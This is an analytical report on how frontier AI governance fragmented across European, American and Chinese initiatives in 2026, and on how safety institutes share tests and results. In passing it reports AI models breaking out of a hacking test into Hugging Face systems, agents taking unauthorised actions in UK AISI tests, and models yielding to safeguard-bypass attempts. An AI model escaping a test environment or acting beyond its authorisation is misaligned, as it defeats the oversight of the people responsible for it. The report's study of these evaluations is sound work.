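A government that depends on another country's experts will learn only what that country wants to share. Britain and Germany expressed this concern in the *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce. They want governments to "retain an expert, up to date understanding" of what advanced systems can do. The Mythos affair supports their concern, since Britain had first-hand results months before the EU did.

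Distrust of American technology predates Mythos. In 2025 Friedrich Merz, then Germany's new chancellor, wanted to "achieve independence from the USA" step by step, and the Dutch parliament passed eight resolutions urging the government to replace American software and hardware, according to Brookings' *Will Donald Trump make European tech great again*. Governments also use AI events to promote their own industries. At the Paris summit, von der Leyen presented InvestAI, a €200 billion initiative, alongside the private investments Macron announced. When Britain refused to sign the summit's closing statement, a government spokesperson cited "our own national interest, ensuring the balance between opportunity and security", Tech Monitor reported.

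These interests explain national testing institutes well. An institute may need secret information from its country's intelligence services, and its government will want answers in a crisis without having to ask another government first.

The desire for expertise and investment explains the separate declarations less well. A country can have its own experts and still join a common forum. Britain and Germany issued their statement together, and France and Germany agreed to link their institutes before the German one had formally opened. Joining may even benefit industry, because a company that sells in several countries saves money when the rules match. A government with only these aims would have had little reason to write another declaration seven weeks after the last one.

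### Washington makes its own arrangements

Most of the leading Western developers are American, and the US government has preferred to deal with them directly. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked for a month of access to advanced models before their release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The administration kept the framework for reviewing the models confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, urged Trump to publish it. Foreign governments couldn't read the framework either, so they could hardly join or copy the procedure.

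On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies made voluntary promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Euronews described it as an accord to "self-police" (*AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was also considering whether to give the accord legal force. By 3 December, the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

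The White House accord and the Paris Call both rely on promises and outside checks, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. But no foreign state took part in the White House accord, so European governments could not have joined it. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Starting another initiative was one of the few options left for a government that wanted a say in how American laboratories manage their risks.

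Washington has pressed other countries to regulate lightly as well. In June 2026 it gathered signatures for the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The text itself is milder, because the signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" but don't mention the AI Act or promise to repeal anything. A government could sign it and keep a demanding safety law if it described the law as good for growth.

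A few days later, an EU spokesman insisted that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", although the EU had sent a delegation to the United States to prepare a dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). In the same article, Omran Sharaf of the United Arab Emirates' foreign ministry hoped that partners could apply similar standards together "rather than having something that gets imposed". Both remarks suggest that American pressure gave governments a reason to organise among themselves.

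The British case is more ambiguous. Rachovitsa interprets Britain's refusal to sign in Paris as a move towards American priorities, but the spokesperson quoted by Tech Monitor denied this, saying "This isn't about the US". The denial is weak evidence, since a government would probably deny such influence whether or not it existed. Britain's later conduct is more useful evidence, because it signed the Paris Call in November 2026 although the United States did not, so by then it was willing to act without the United States.

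### Pax Silica

The clearest example of an outside power drawing countries into its own initiative is Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries, including Britain, signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed the AI Opportunity statement, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

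Pax Silica is mainly about trade and investment, but it touches on frontier AI. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, which the Lithuanian government has published, members encourage partnerships on technologies including "frontier foundation models". They also want to protect sensitive technology from undue access or control and to reduce excessive dependencies, but they do not promise to test models or report incidents.

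The EU hesitated before joining Pax Silica, a US-led chip alliance. At the start of June, three member states already belonged, but the EU was still debating whether to sign, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026). France, among the most vocal sceptics, called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe" and incompatible with technological sovereignty, the EU's aim of relying less on foreign suppliers. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) repeats these remarks from a Euronews report. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in stressing the dispute, but it also reports the Commission's reassurance that the declaration is not legally binding.

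The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU even though France feared that Europe would become more dependent on its American partners. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), published on 25 June, the Commission argued that international cooperation would contribute to technological sovereignty. France had appealed to the same principle to reach the opposite conclusion, but the Commission expected American partners to make Europe's chip supply more secure.

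Analysts disagree about Washington's motives. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, argues that the US National Security Strategy treats a fragmented Europe as easier to manage. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* emphasises that the United States needs its partners' support and investment, and wants to discourage them from going their own way or choosing less secure AI. Washington accepted the EU's signature as a bloc, which is some evidence that it did not set out to divide Europe.

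In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the risk to their freedom to regulate and the word "superintelligence", according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). An executive order in September had required American agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). In Europe the word usually means only the hypothetical AI that some campaigners want to ban, so a European government that signed might have seemed to be promising to help build it.

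The United States went ahead with a smaller group. Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration in mid-November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes it as an effort to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The disputed wording seems to have stayed in the declaration, since *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) refers to "super intelligence supply chains".

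Neither the EU nor any member state signed. Their earlier objections are the obvious explanation, but they probably don't fully explain why so few countries signed. Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan, which an American official said were joining Pax Silica in June, are also missing from the November list, and nobody reported similar complaints from them.

The November list also shows that Washington's influence is limited. Five of the ten signatories, including Britain and Japan, had already signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call or the Paris Call. Britain signed both the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration within a week. It could do so because the Paris Call concerns the safety of models, while the San Francisco Declaration mainly concerns the supply and protection of technology. Governments would have to choose between such initiatives only if an American text required its signatories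 to give up safety rules, and the published texts of June 2026 contain no such requirement.

### Beijing's alternative

China responded to the San Francisco Declaration by accusing the Americans of building an "exclusive small circle". *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, warned that excluding China would raise costs and slow innovation. China had already proposed its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. It was still only a proposal in June 2026.

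Guey and colleagues compared WAICO with 14 other bodies and agreements, recording who may join each one and scoring how strongly it emphasises different principles. Their index adds the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracts those for rights and safety. WAICO scores +2, the Bletchley summit −1 and the AI Act −2. WAICO would also admit any sovereign state regardless of its values, whereas bodies such as the Council of Europe's AI convention tie membership to human rights and democracy. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel are just as open and emphasise development as much, but they are also based on human rights. Only China's own Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, at +1.5, combines open membership with an index score close to WAICO's.

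The exact scores deserve some caution. Three principles raise the index and only two lower it, so a body that fully embraced all five would score +1 and look closer to China than to Europe. The researchers also compared a founding announcement with finished laws, which are usually narrower, and WAICO's plans do include safety and controllability among their principles. On a separate scale for how much of an organisation exists, from a charter to a budget, WAICO scored one point out of five.

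WAICO is a much better example of competitive regime creation than anything Europe produced in 2026. China, its founder, objects to clubs that select members by their values and has designed a body that does not. Guey and colleagues add that this does not make WAICO effective, because China has yet to explain who would fund it and who would make its decisions.

WAICO might give European governments a reason to offer poorer countries something before China does. The Finnish-Norwegian Call would fit this motive, because its signatories want countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluations, and Kenya and South Africa were among its first supporters. But Finland and Norway did not mention WAICO, and they had reason to seek support outside Europe even without a Chinese rival, because frontier AI could harm people anywhere. Kenya could also join WAICO without withdrawing from the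 Call, since China's plans contain no condition that would exclude it.

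## Does fragmentation do more harm than good?

Fragmentation clearly harms states that have no seat in the main forums, and it can leave some dangers that no institution covers. There is much less evidence that it has raised AI developers' costs or driven them out of Europe. Its best-documented benefit is backup, as when UK AISI could test Mythos in the spring of 2026 and no EU body could. On balance, having several testing institutes seems useful, while the separate declarations have so far done little measurable good or harm.

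### The case for and against one central body

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other treaties to compare a single international AI body with several separate ones. It was published three years before the first AI safety institute opened. The paper treats centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, the World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees most rules on world trade, whereas hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment. Of the paper's six criteria, two favour a central body, two count against it, and two could go either way depending on how the body is designed.

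One argument for a central body is that it would have more political power, because governments and other organisations would find it harder to ignore. The WTO is so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with its rules. Cihon and colleagues present this as a sign of effective authority, but it also suggests that a powerful AI body could discourage stricter rules elsewhere if it were controlled by governments that want light rules.

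A single body is also more efficient and easier to take part in. One secretariat and one series of meetings cost less than several, which matters most to poorer states and campaign groups. Separate bodies also have to compete for the same few experts, as those in London and Berlin may soon do.

Centralised governance can be slow to set up and brittle once in place. Governments took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and another eight to bring it into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed to cut tariffs by 26 per cent after eight months of talks. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to achieve a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. It took longer partly because it had more members, but it also covered services and intellectual property. Once established, a central body may adapt badly, as the International Labour Organization did when it struggled to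 reform itself in the 1990s. It also gives lobbyists a single target, although a fragmented system favours rich companies and states, which can afford to attend every meeting.

Another argument against a central body is that it can rarely have both a wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations light so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. Three of the four AI texts below show a similar pattern.

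| Text | Governments | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration | 90 | Nothing binding; recognises voluntary measures by industry |
| Finnish-Norwegian Call | 20, plus the Commission's president | Nothing binding; asks companies for mandatory testing |
| Paris Call | 9 | Nothing binding; promises a common evaluation framework and exchange of incident reports |
| EU AI Act | 27 | Binding duties, with fines |

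The AI Act is the exception, since it combines a fairly large membership with strict rules. The 27 member states had already given the EU the power to make law for a common market, and a majority of them can outvote a reluctant government. A new international AI body would start without these powers.

Forum shopping, in which governments take an issue to whichever body suits them best, can help or hurt. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from the UN's trade and development conference to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners and some governments, disappointed by talks on anti-personnel mines in the UN's conventional-weapons forum, took the issue elsewhere and achieved a ban, the Ottawa Treaty.

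The sixth criterion, policy coordination, also depends on design. A central body can prevent contradictory rules, but separate bodies can also adjust to one another. Many trade agreements came together in the WTO, though this took decades.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than a patchwork, but that a badly designed one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommended watching the existing bodies before replacing them. Their follow-up paper, *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), also draws on security agreements and finds much the same trade-offs.

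In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review of a later book by Maas, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) objects to treating the design of AI governance separately from power. He complains that the book often discusses what "we" should do about AI, when the states and companies that could act have different kinds of power and little incentive to use them for a common purpose. For example, a central body would probably not have got UK AISI early access to Mythos 5.1 unless Washington or Anthropic had wanted it to. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) had partly conceded this, writing that the real problem might be geopolitical rather than structural.

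Chesterman also notes that governments usually build major institutions after a disaster. They founded the United Nations after the Second World War and the International Atomic Energy Agency after Hiroshima. At a UN summit in 2024, they showed no interest in an ambitious AI body and lacked the money for one. Earlier that year, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had predicted several overlapping institutions rather than a single one. The practical choice in 2026 may therefore have been between several weak bodies and none, and fragmentation looks better compared with having no institutions than with an ideal central one.

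### More than a hundred institutions

Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg mapped this patchwork in *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Guey and colleagues, who built on the study, its sample contains more than a hundred international AI institutions. Geith's related work, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, covers 2015 to 2024 and describes such a complex in terms of its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy.

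The 2025 study found that the institutions have no hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe and differ only slightly in function. Many bodies therefore do similar things, which supports the complaint about duplicated effort but also means that others could take over some of the work if one failed. The lack of hierarchy is a problem mainly when two bodies give contradictory instructions, because nobody can settle the dispute.

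The study doesn't show whether the institutions make AI safer. Two regulators issuing contradictory orders could do more harm than a hundred bodies publishing similar principles, which may only waste some officials' time. The data also predate the newest bodies.

The idea of a regime complex may not fit every part of AI governance either. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that the idea describes the governance of commercial AI reasonably well, but that rival powers' plans for the most advanced systems are "opposed security architectures". On this view, lessons from trade or environmental governance apply better to relations between the UK, France and the EU than to those between the US and China. The European governments have overlapping aims, and several have signed the same texts.

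### Absent states, gaps and weaker promises

The harm to participation is the easiest to document. In 2024 the United Nations looked at seven important AI initiatives outside the UN. Chesterman, who worked on the report, says that only seven states were party to all of them and a hundred others to none. No more than seven states could have been party to all of them, because one was a statement by G7 ministers. The hundred states that were party to none are a more serious concern. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) likewise finds that only a few states take part continuously in the most significant efforts.

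States can be absent from a forum because nobody invited them or because they can't afford to attend. More open invitations would solve the first problem without changing the number of forums, but each new forum makes the second worse. In 2026, a small ministry that wanted to follow frontier AI had to cover New Delhi in February, the UN General Assembly in September and Paris in November, plus any technical meetings in between. Video links helped in Paris, and Kenya and Sierra Leone each signed one of the autumn's texts, but a government needs more staff to influence a draft than to sign the finished version.

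Separate bodies can also leave gaps or work against each other, because each judges a problem by its own mandate. For example, the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting refrigerants with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so their use contributed to climate change. Governments resolved this conflict only with the Kigali Amendment, almost three decades later.

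Something similar could happen with AI. A body that wants to spread the technology's benefits might encourage companies to publish their models' weights, while a safety institute worries that users will remove the safeguards. Both would be doing their jobs, and neither could overrule the other.

The comparison has limits. Scientists could measure how much a kilogram of each gas warmed the climate, and much the same governments belonged to the ozone and climate treaties. The risks and benefits of open weights have no such common measure, and frontier AI changes too quickly for a correction that takes thirty years. The ozone case is also an argument for narrow bodies, because the Montreal Protocol did a great deal of good despite a serious blind spot. Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

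Some gaps in AI governance don't come from fragmentation. Governments wanted the exemptions for military AI in the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty, and they would probably have demanded them from a single body too. Chesterman thinks the main gap is the lack of red lines against AI that people cannot control or contain. Merging institutions wouldn't create those red lines if the leading states and companies didn't want them.

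Competition for signatures could weaken commitments in a similar way. If two governments are each promoting a declaration, a company can threaten to sign only the milder one, which gives both hosts a reason to soften their drafts. But hosts seem to soften their texts to win over reluctant participants whether or not there is a rival forum. The Paris climate agreement, for example, became weaker inside a single UN process. In autumn 2026, the September signatories asked for mandatory testing, while the November ones promised outside evaluation only where appropriate. This difference doesn't show that competition weakened the November text, because Macron wanted companies to sign, and they would have had the same objections if the Finnish-Norwegian Call had never existed.

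### Compliance costs and lenient jurisdictions

Companies complain more about conflicting laws than about conflicting declarations. Suppose a company sells in five jurisdictions, and each requires its own paperwork at a cost of €1 million. If all five accepted the same documents, the company would save €4 million. That is 0.02 per cent of annual turnover for a developer with €20 billion, but 10 per cent for a start-up with €40 million. Differences between rules can therefore protect large companies from smaller rivals.

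*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) supports this argument with the history of mobile phones. In the 1990s and early 2000s, networks used two incompatible standards, GSM and CDMA. Large companies such as Nokia and Qualcomm thrived, while small handset makers couldn't afford to support both. The comparison with AI is loose, because a phone maker had to build different hardware for each standard, whereas a model developer can often sell the same model everywhere and prepare different documents for each jurisdiction.

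The report, which Google's philanthropic arm funded, contains no estimate of what conflicting AI rules cost. It quotes a finding by the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum that effective digital trade rules raise certain kinds of digital trade by 11 to 44 per cent in successive years. That finding concerns trade agreements in general, and countries that sign them may already be trading more with each other. A government can't use it to estimate how much a common AI safety test would save.

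Fattahi (2026), in *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*, goes further and claims that multinational companies cannot build unified compliance programmes. Yet he also expects EU requirements to be the effective ceiling for companies' operations worldwide. If he is right about the ceiling, many companies could adopt the EU's rules everywhere and handle the remaining differences separately. That would be expensive, mostly because the rules are strict and only partly because they differ between jurisdictions. Fattahi offers no measured costs either, and his forecast that the Act's rules for high-risk systems would bring the first significant enforcement actions after August 2026 has already failed, because lawmakers postponed those rules.

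Frontier developers can't yet face much duplicated legal work between the EU and Britain, because Britain has no equivalent of Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. A British law with different tests or deadlines would change that. Few start-ups will train a model above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the burden on small companies comes mainly from other parts of the Act, such as the rules for recruitment tools and medical devices.

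Another worry is regulatory arbitrage, in which a company chooses a jurisdiction for its weaker rules. Chesterman writes that companies are apt to do this, and Fattahi predicts that some AI development will move as the gap between the EU and the United States widens. Neither names an AI company that has moved for this reason.

There is also a good argument that moving would achieve little. The AI Act's duties depend on selling in the EU, so a developer that moves from Paris to London still has them unless it gives up its EU customers. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* discusses conditions under which the EU can set rules for the rest of the world, including producers' limited ability to take their business elsewhere.

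Location matters more when a law depends on where the work takes place, as in Getty Images' British copyright case against Stability AI. Other developers could see that case as a reason to train abroad, although nothing suggests that Stability AI chose its training location to avoid British law.

A company can also stay where it is and withhold or delay a product. In June 2024, Apple announced that EU users would not get its Apple Intelligence features that year, citing the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The features reached European iPhones the following spring, in the same update that added French, German, Italian and Spanish, so translation may explain part of the delay. In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would withhold a new model from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty but release it in Britain, where the data protection law is nearly the same. This suggests that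 Meta's concern was how regulators would apply the law.

Both companies were in dispute with EU regulators at the time, so they had an interest in showing Europeans what they could lose through regulation. The laws in question concerned competition and personal data, not the safety of frontier models. Europeans lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of an American order.

Europe's weakness in AI is not good evidence of arbitrage either. Carnegie Endowment (2025) blames persistent underfunding, divided markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure. If it is right, a developer might leave Paris for California to find investors and computing power even under identical safety laws. Divided markets are an argument for more common rules inside the EU, but not necessarily for weaker ones.

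A better test would compare when the same model becomes available in the EU, Britain and the United States. A delay only in the EU would suggest that EU law was the cause, especially if the developer had already prepared the model for the necessary languages. A delay in both the EU and Britain would suggest another cause, such as a shortage of computing power or American restrictions.

### What separate bodies can offer

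Mythos is the clearest case of one testing body serving as a back-up for another. If the AI Office had been Europe's only testing body in April 2026, no European government would have had its own test results. A single European institute with UK AISI's staff and contacts might also have got access, but nobody had built one. UK AISI was useful partly because it didn't have to wait for the EU.

Legal back-up can work in the other direction. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a company test of their hacking skills and got into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told both the AI Office and the public. A European authority therefore learned of an incident that an American one might have missed, since recent assessments suggest that American state laws may be poorly equipped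 for such events. But the law may not have been why OpenAI told the AI Office, since the company also chose to publish what had happened.

A second tester adds more protection if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose that two institutes each miss a dangerous ability in 20 per cent of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of cases. Now suppose that half of each institute's misses come from a shared blind spot, perhaps because both use the same questions. Both then miss the same 10 per cent of cases. Each also independently misses one-ninth of the remaining 90 per cent, so both miss another 90 × 1/81, or about 1 per cent. The total is about 11 per cent, almost three times as high as with independent mistakes.

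Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, saves other institutes money, but an institute that also copied the British tests would provide a weaker check than one that designed its own. Adding testers also produces more false alarms. If two institutes each wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless models, and their errors are independent, almost 10 per cent of harmless models will be flagged by at least one of them.

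The argument for experiment is that governments can try different methods and copy what works. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that a distributed network can handle AI better than a centralised system. Faveri and colleagues cite Elinor Ostrom's studies of fisheries and water supplies, which show that people can manage a shared resource through many overlapping groups without a central authority. But the people in such groups can often watch one another, and they suffer if the resource fails. AI developers work in private, and an accident may hurt people in countries that had no say.

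Governments seem to be learning from each other. German advisers have studied how UK AISI pays its staff, and Wählisch used UK AISI's mishap with unsupervised agents to argue for tighter controls in Berlin. Governments will find it harder to learn whether the EU's binding duties work better than Britain's voluntary approach. If EU law also makes the models sold in Britain safer, an absence of accidents there would be weak evidence that the voluntary approach works.

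Speed is a more qualified benefit. Leaders launched the Finnish-Norwegian Call and the Paris Call within seven weeks of each other, while the Kyoto Protocol took eleven years from the start of negotiations to its entry into force. But Kyoto set binding targets, and neither Call creates a legal duty. The Ottawa Treaty is a better example, because the governments that left the slower forum produced binding law. It worked without the United States, Russia and China because every country that joined had to destroy its own stockpile of landmines. An AI treaty without the United States and China would leave out the countries where most leading developers are based. It could still affect those developers through the markets they sell in, or through promises such as those companies made in Paris.

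Separate bodies can also respect different values. Guey and colleagues compared fifteen bodies and agreements. None of the eight Western ones treats closing the global development gap as a central goal, while six of the other seven do. African governments may therefore have good reason to want their own strategy as well as a seat in a Western forum. This argument is strongest for uses of AI in schools, courts or hiring, where societies disagree about what is fair. It is weaker for biological weapons or an AI system that escapes human control, because hardly any government wants either.

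### When parallel bodies help and when they hurt

Parallel testing helps when the institutes use partly different methods and their warnings reach someone with the power to act. It becomes harmful if a developer can choose the least demanding tester and present that result as proof of safety. This is a real possibility under voluntary access, because the developer decides who can test the model. The danger is smaller in the EU, where the AI Office can insist on its own evaluation.

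Different laws can coexist if the strictest one applies to everyone who sells in a large market and companies can reuse most of their compliance work elsewhere. They do more damage when one law forbids what another requires, or when a company can avoid its duties by moving a data centre. The EU and Britain are still closer to the first case, but they would move towards the second if Britain set its own definitions and deadlines without regard to the EU's.

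The effect of fragmented declarations depends on whether a smaller group uses its own text to go further or to avoid a stricter one. The Paris signatories went further on shutdown mechanisms. But if France or Britain later cited the Paris Call as a reason not to discuss capability thresholds, having two texts would have made a common limit harder to reach.

Cihon and colleagues proposed monitoring any patchwork of governance bodies for whether they contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps without waiting for a central authority. Europe did fairly well on the first two in 2026. The autumn's texts are compatible, and the institutes in London, Paris and Berlin talk to one another. Europe did worse on filling gaps. If a test showed that a new model could escape its developer's control, several governments might need to act within days. A patchwork handles this kind of case worst because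 each body can wait for another to move, and European governments have not agreed which of them should convene the others.

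## Can one country use another's tests, incident reports and standards?

A government can learn much from another country's tests of an AI model if it knows the settings used. Incident reports are harder to share, because countries classify incidents differently and keep some details secret. Technical standards could one day connect European and British rules, but the existing ones mostly cover how a company manages AI, not how dangerous a frontier model is. Neither the AI Act nor the EU–UK trade agreement provides for mutual recognition of AI tests, under which a test or approval from one jurisdiction would count in the other.

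### Why two institutes can test one model and disagree

In the autumn of 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave the same school maths problems to the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore first measured 89.9 per cent correct answers, Britain 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The teams compared their code and logs, and traced the differences to limits on answer length and how their software picked out the final result. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

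In a reading test, the teams deliberately used different methods. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. The teams in Singapore and Britain used basic instructions and got scores of 77.5 and 73.3. All three scores are correct, but the American one is closer to what the model can do when experts use it, and the British one is closer to what a casual user would get.

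A model can cross a capability threshold simply because testers allow it more attempts. Suppose two governments agree to consult each other once a model can solve half of a set of hacking tasks. Their institutes test a model that has a 20 per cent chance of solving each task on a single attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it solves a task at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.8ᵏ.

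| Attempts per task | Tasks solved at least once | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Below the threshold |
| 3 | 49% | Below the threshold |
| 4 | 59% | Above the threshold |
| 10 | 89% | Above the threshold |

An institute that allows three attempts would see no reason for a meeting, while one that allows four would call for one. This difference arises only if the model solves some tasks on one attempt and fails them on another. If it always solved the same fifth of the tasks and never solved the others, both institutes would measure 20 per cent. Real models are often inconsistent. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks. One model solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 39.

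Governments would have to decide whether to use the success rate on the first attempt or the chance of at least one success in several attempts. Counting several attempts is realistic when an attacker can try again unnoticed, since one success is enough. If a failed attempt sets off an alarm, the first-attempt rate is a better guide.

The computing budget has a similar effect. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how long a hacking task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's chance of success falls below 80 per cent. For the best models, this length rose from about two hours to 14 when the institute raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. But the two models Seah and colleagues tested gained almost nothing when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 5 million. UK AISI found that newer models make better use of a large budget, which probably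 explains much of the difference. A budget that was large enough for last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's.

Two institutes may also be testing different configurations of nominally the same model. UK AISI switched off some of the developers' safeguards for its July 2026 tests, in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions. Xinhua (2026) reported that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Anthropic objected that the set-up did not represent any model it had released, and OpenAI objected that the conditions did not reflect normal use. These objections are fair if a government wants to know what customers can do with the model. But UK AISI was looking for the models' maximum ability, which matters more if somebody steals the weights or gets around the safeguards. If ENISA tested Mythos 5 with all safeguards active, it could reach a much milder verdict without either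 institution being wrong.

### What happened when the institutes tested together

The 2024 pilot was the first of three joint exercises by members of the International Network. The members used the exercises mainly to improve their methods, not to decide whether a model was safe.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading and a multilingual test | 14 in the multilingual test |
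| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Requests involving privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards | 10 |
| Results in July 2025 | The same nine | Two models as agents on fraud and data leaks; two others on hacking | 156 on fraud and data leaks per language; 119 on hacking | 9 on fraud and data leaks |

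The American institute helped lead the pilot but did not take part in the other two.

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers in 85.1 per cent of cases on average and the other in 73.7 per cent. Both tended to be somewhat safer in English than in other languages and were weakest against attempts to bypass their safeguards.

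A third model also scored the answers, and its scores differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. It often scored an answer as acceptable when the answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. An institute that relied on automatic scoring could therefore rate the same model as safer than an institute that used human reviewers would.

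National law complicates the scoring further. The Canadian team noticed that one prompt about misusing a work by T. S. Eliot was not a valid copyright test in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. A regulator elsewhere could not simply adopt the Canadian score for that prompt. The problem is smaller for tests about biological weapons or hacking, where countries' laws have more in common.

The third exercise tested agents, which proved harder to judge than chatbots. In tasks on fraud and data leaks, the two agents behaved safely about 46 and 23 per cent of the time. Reviewers disagreed about some of the tasks, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two automatic judges' verdicts differed from the human reviewers' in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases. Singapore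 and South Korea later jointly tested how agents leak data during routine work (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026).

The hacking part of the exercise is the best precedent for cooperation between Britain and the EU. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the same tests on the same two models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also describes the AI Office's role. The three first agreed on a common set-up, then each varied different settings. Faults in the test environment affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed, so some failures may have had little to do with the models' ability.

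Even the accounts of the results don't quite match. According to Seah and colleagues, Model E did worse when the testers made its output more random, and Model F hardly changed. UK AISI's summary swaps the two models. A government with only the summary could not tell which account was right, so there is good reason to share logs as well as conclusions.

### The guidance of July 2026

Britain, which coordinated the Network in 2026, had promised guidance by July on how to evaluate models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The resulting guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), covers many of the problems that the joint exercises had exposed. It recommends that institutes comparing models always score answers the same way. They may still use different prompts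 to find out the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another.

Testers should not improve their prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. The guidance suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final test. Testers should also record the model version, the company that runs it, which safeguards were active and the number of attempts, and keep complete logs. With this information, a second institute could work out why its score differs.

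The guidance covers automated capability tests that use existing question sets. It leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and the interpretation of results. Governments most need to agree on these subjects before they can share a capability threshold. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will pay particular attention to agents next.

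The United States has meanwhile moved ahead on one of the missing subjects, how to measure how much AI helps people carry out tasks. On 24 November, its standards agency, NIST, released a draft on this for public comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft could become the basis for common guidance, since the Network's July document already builds on an earlier NIST draft. It could also give the United States more influence over the method. In February, NIST (2026) announced that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

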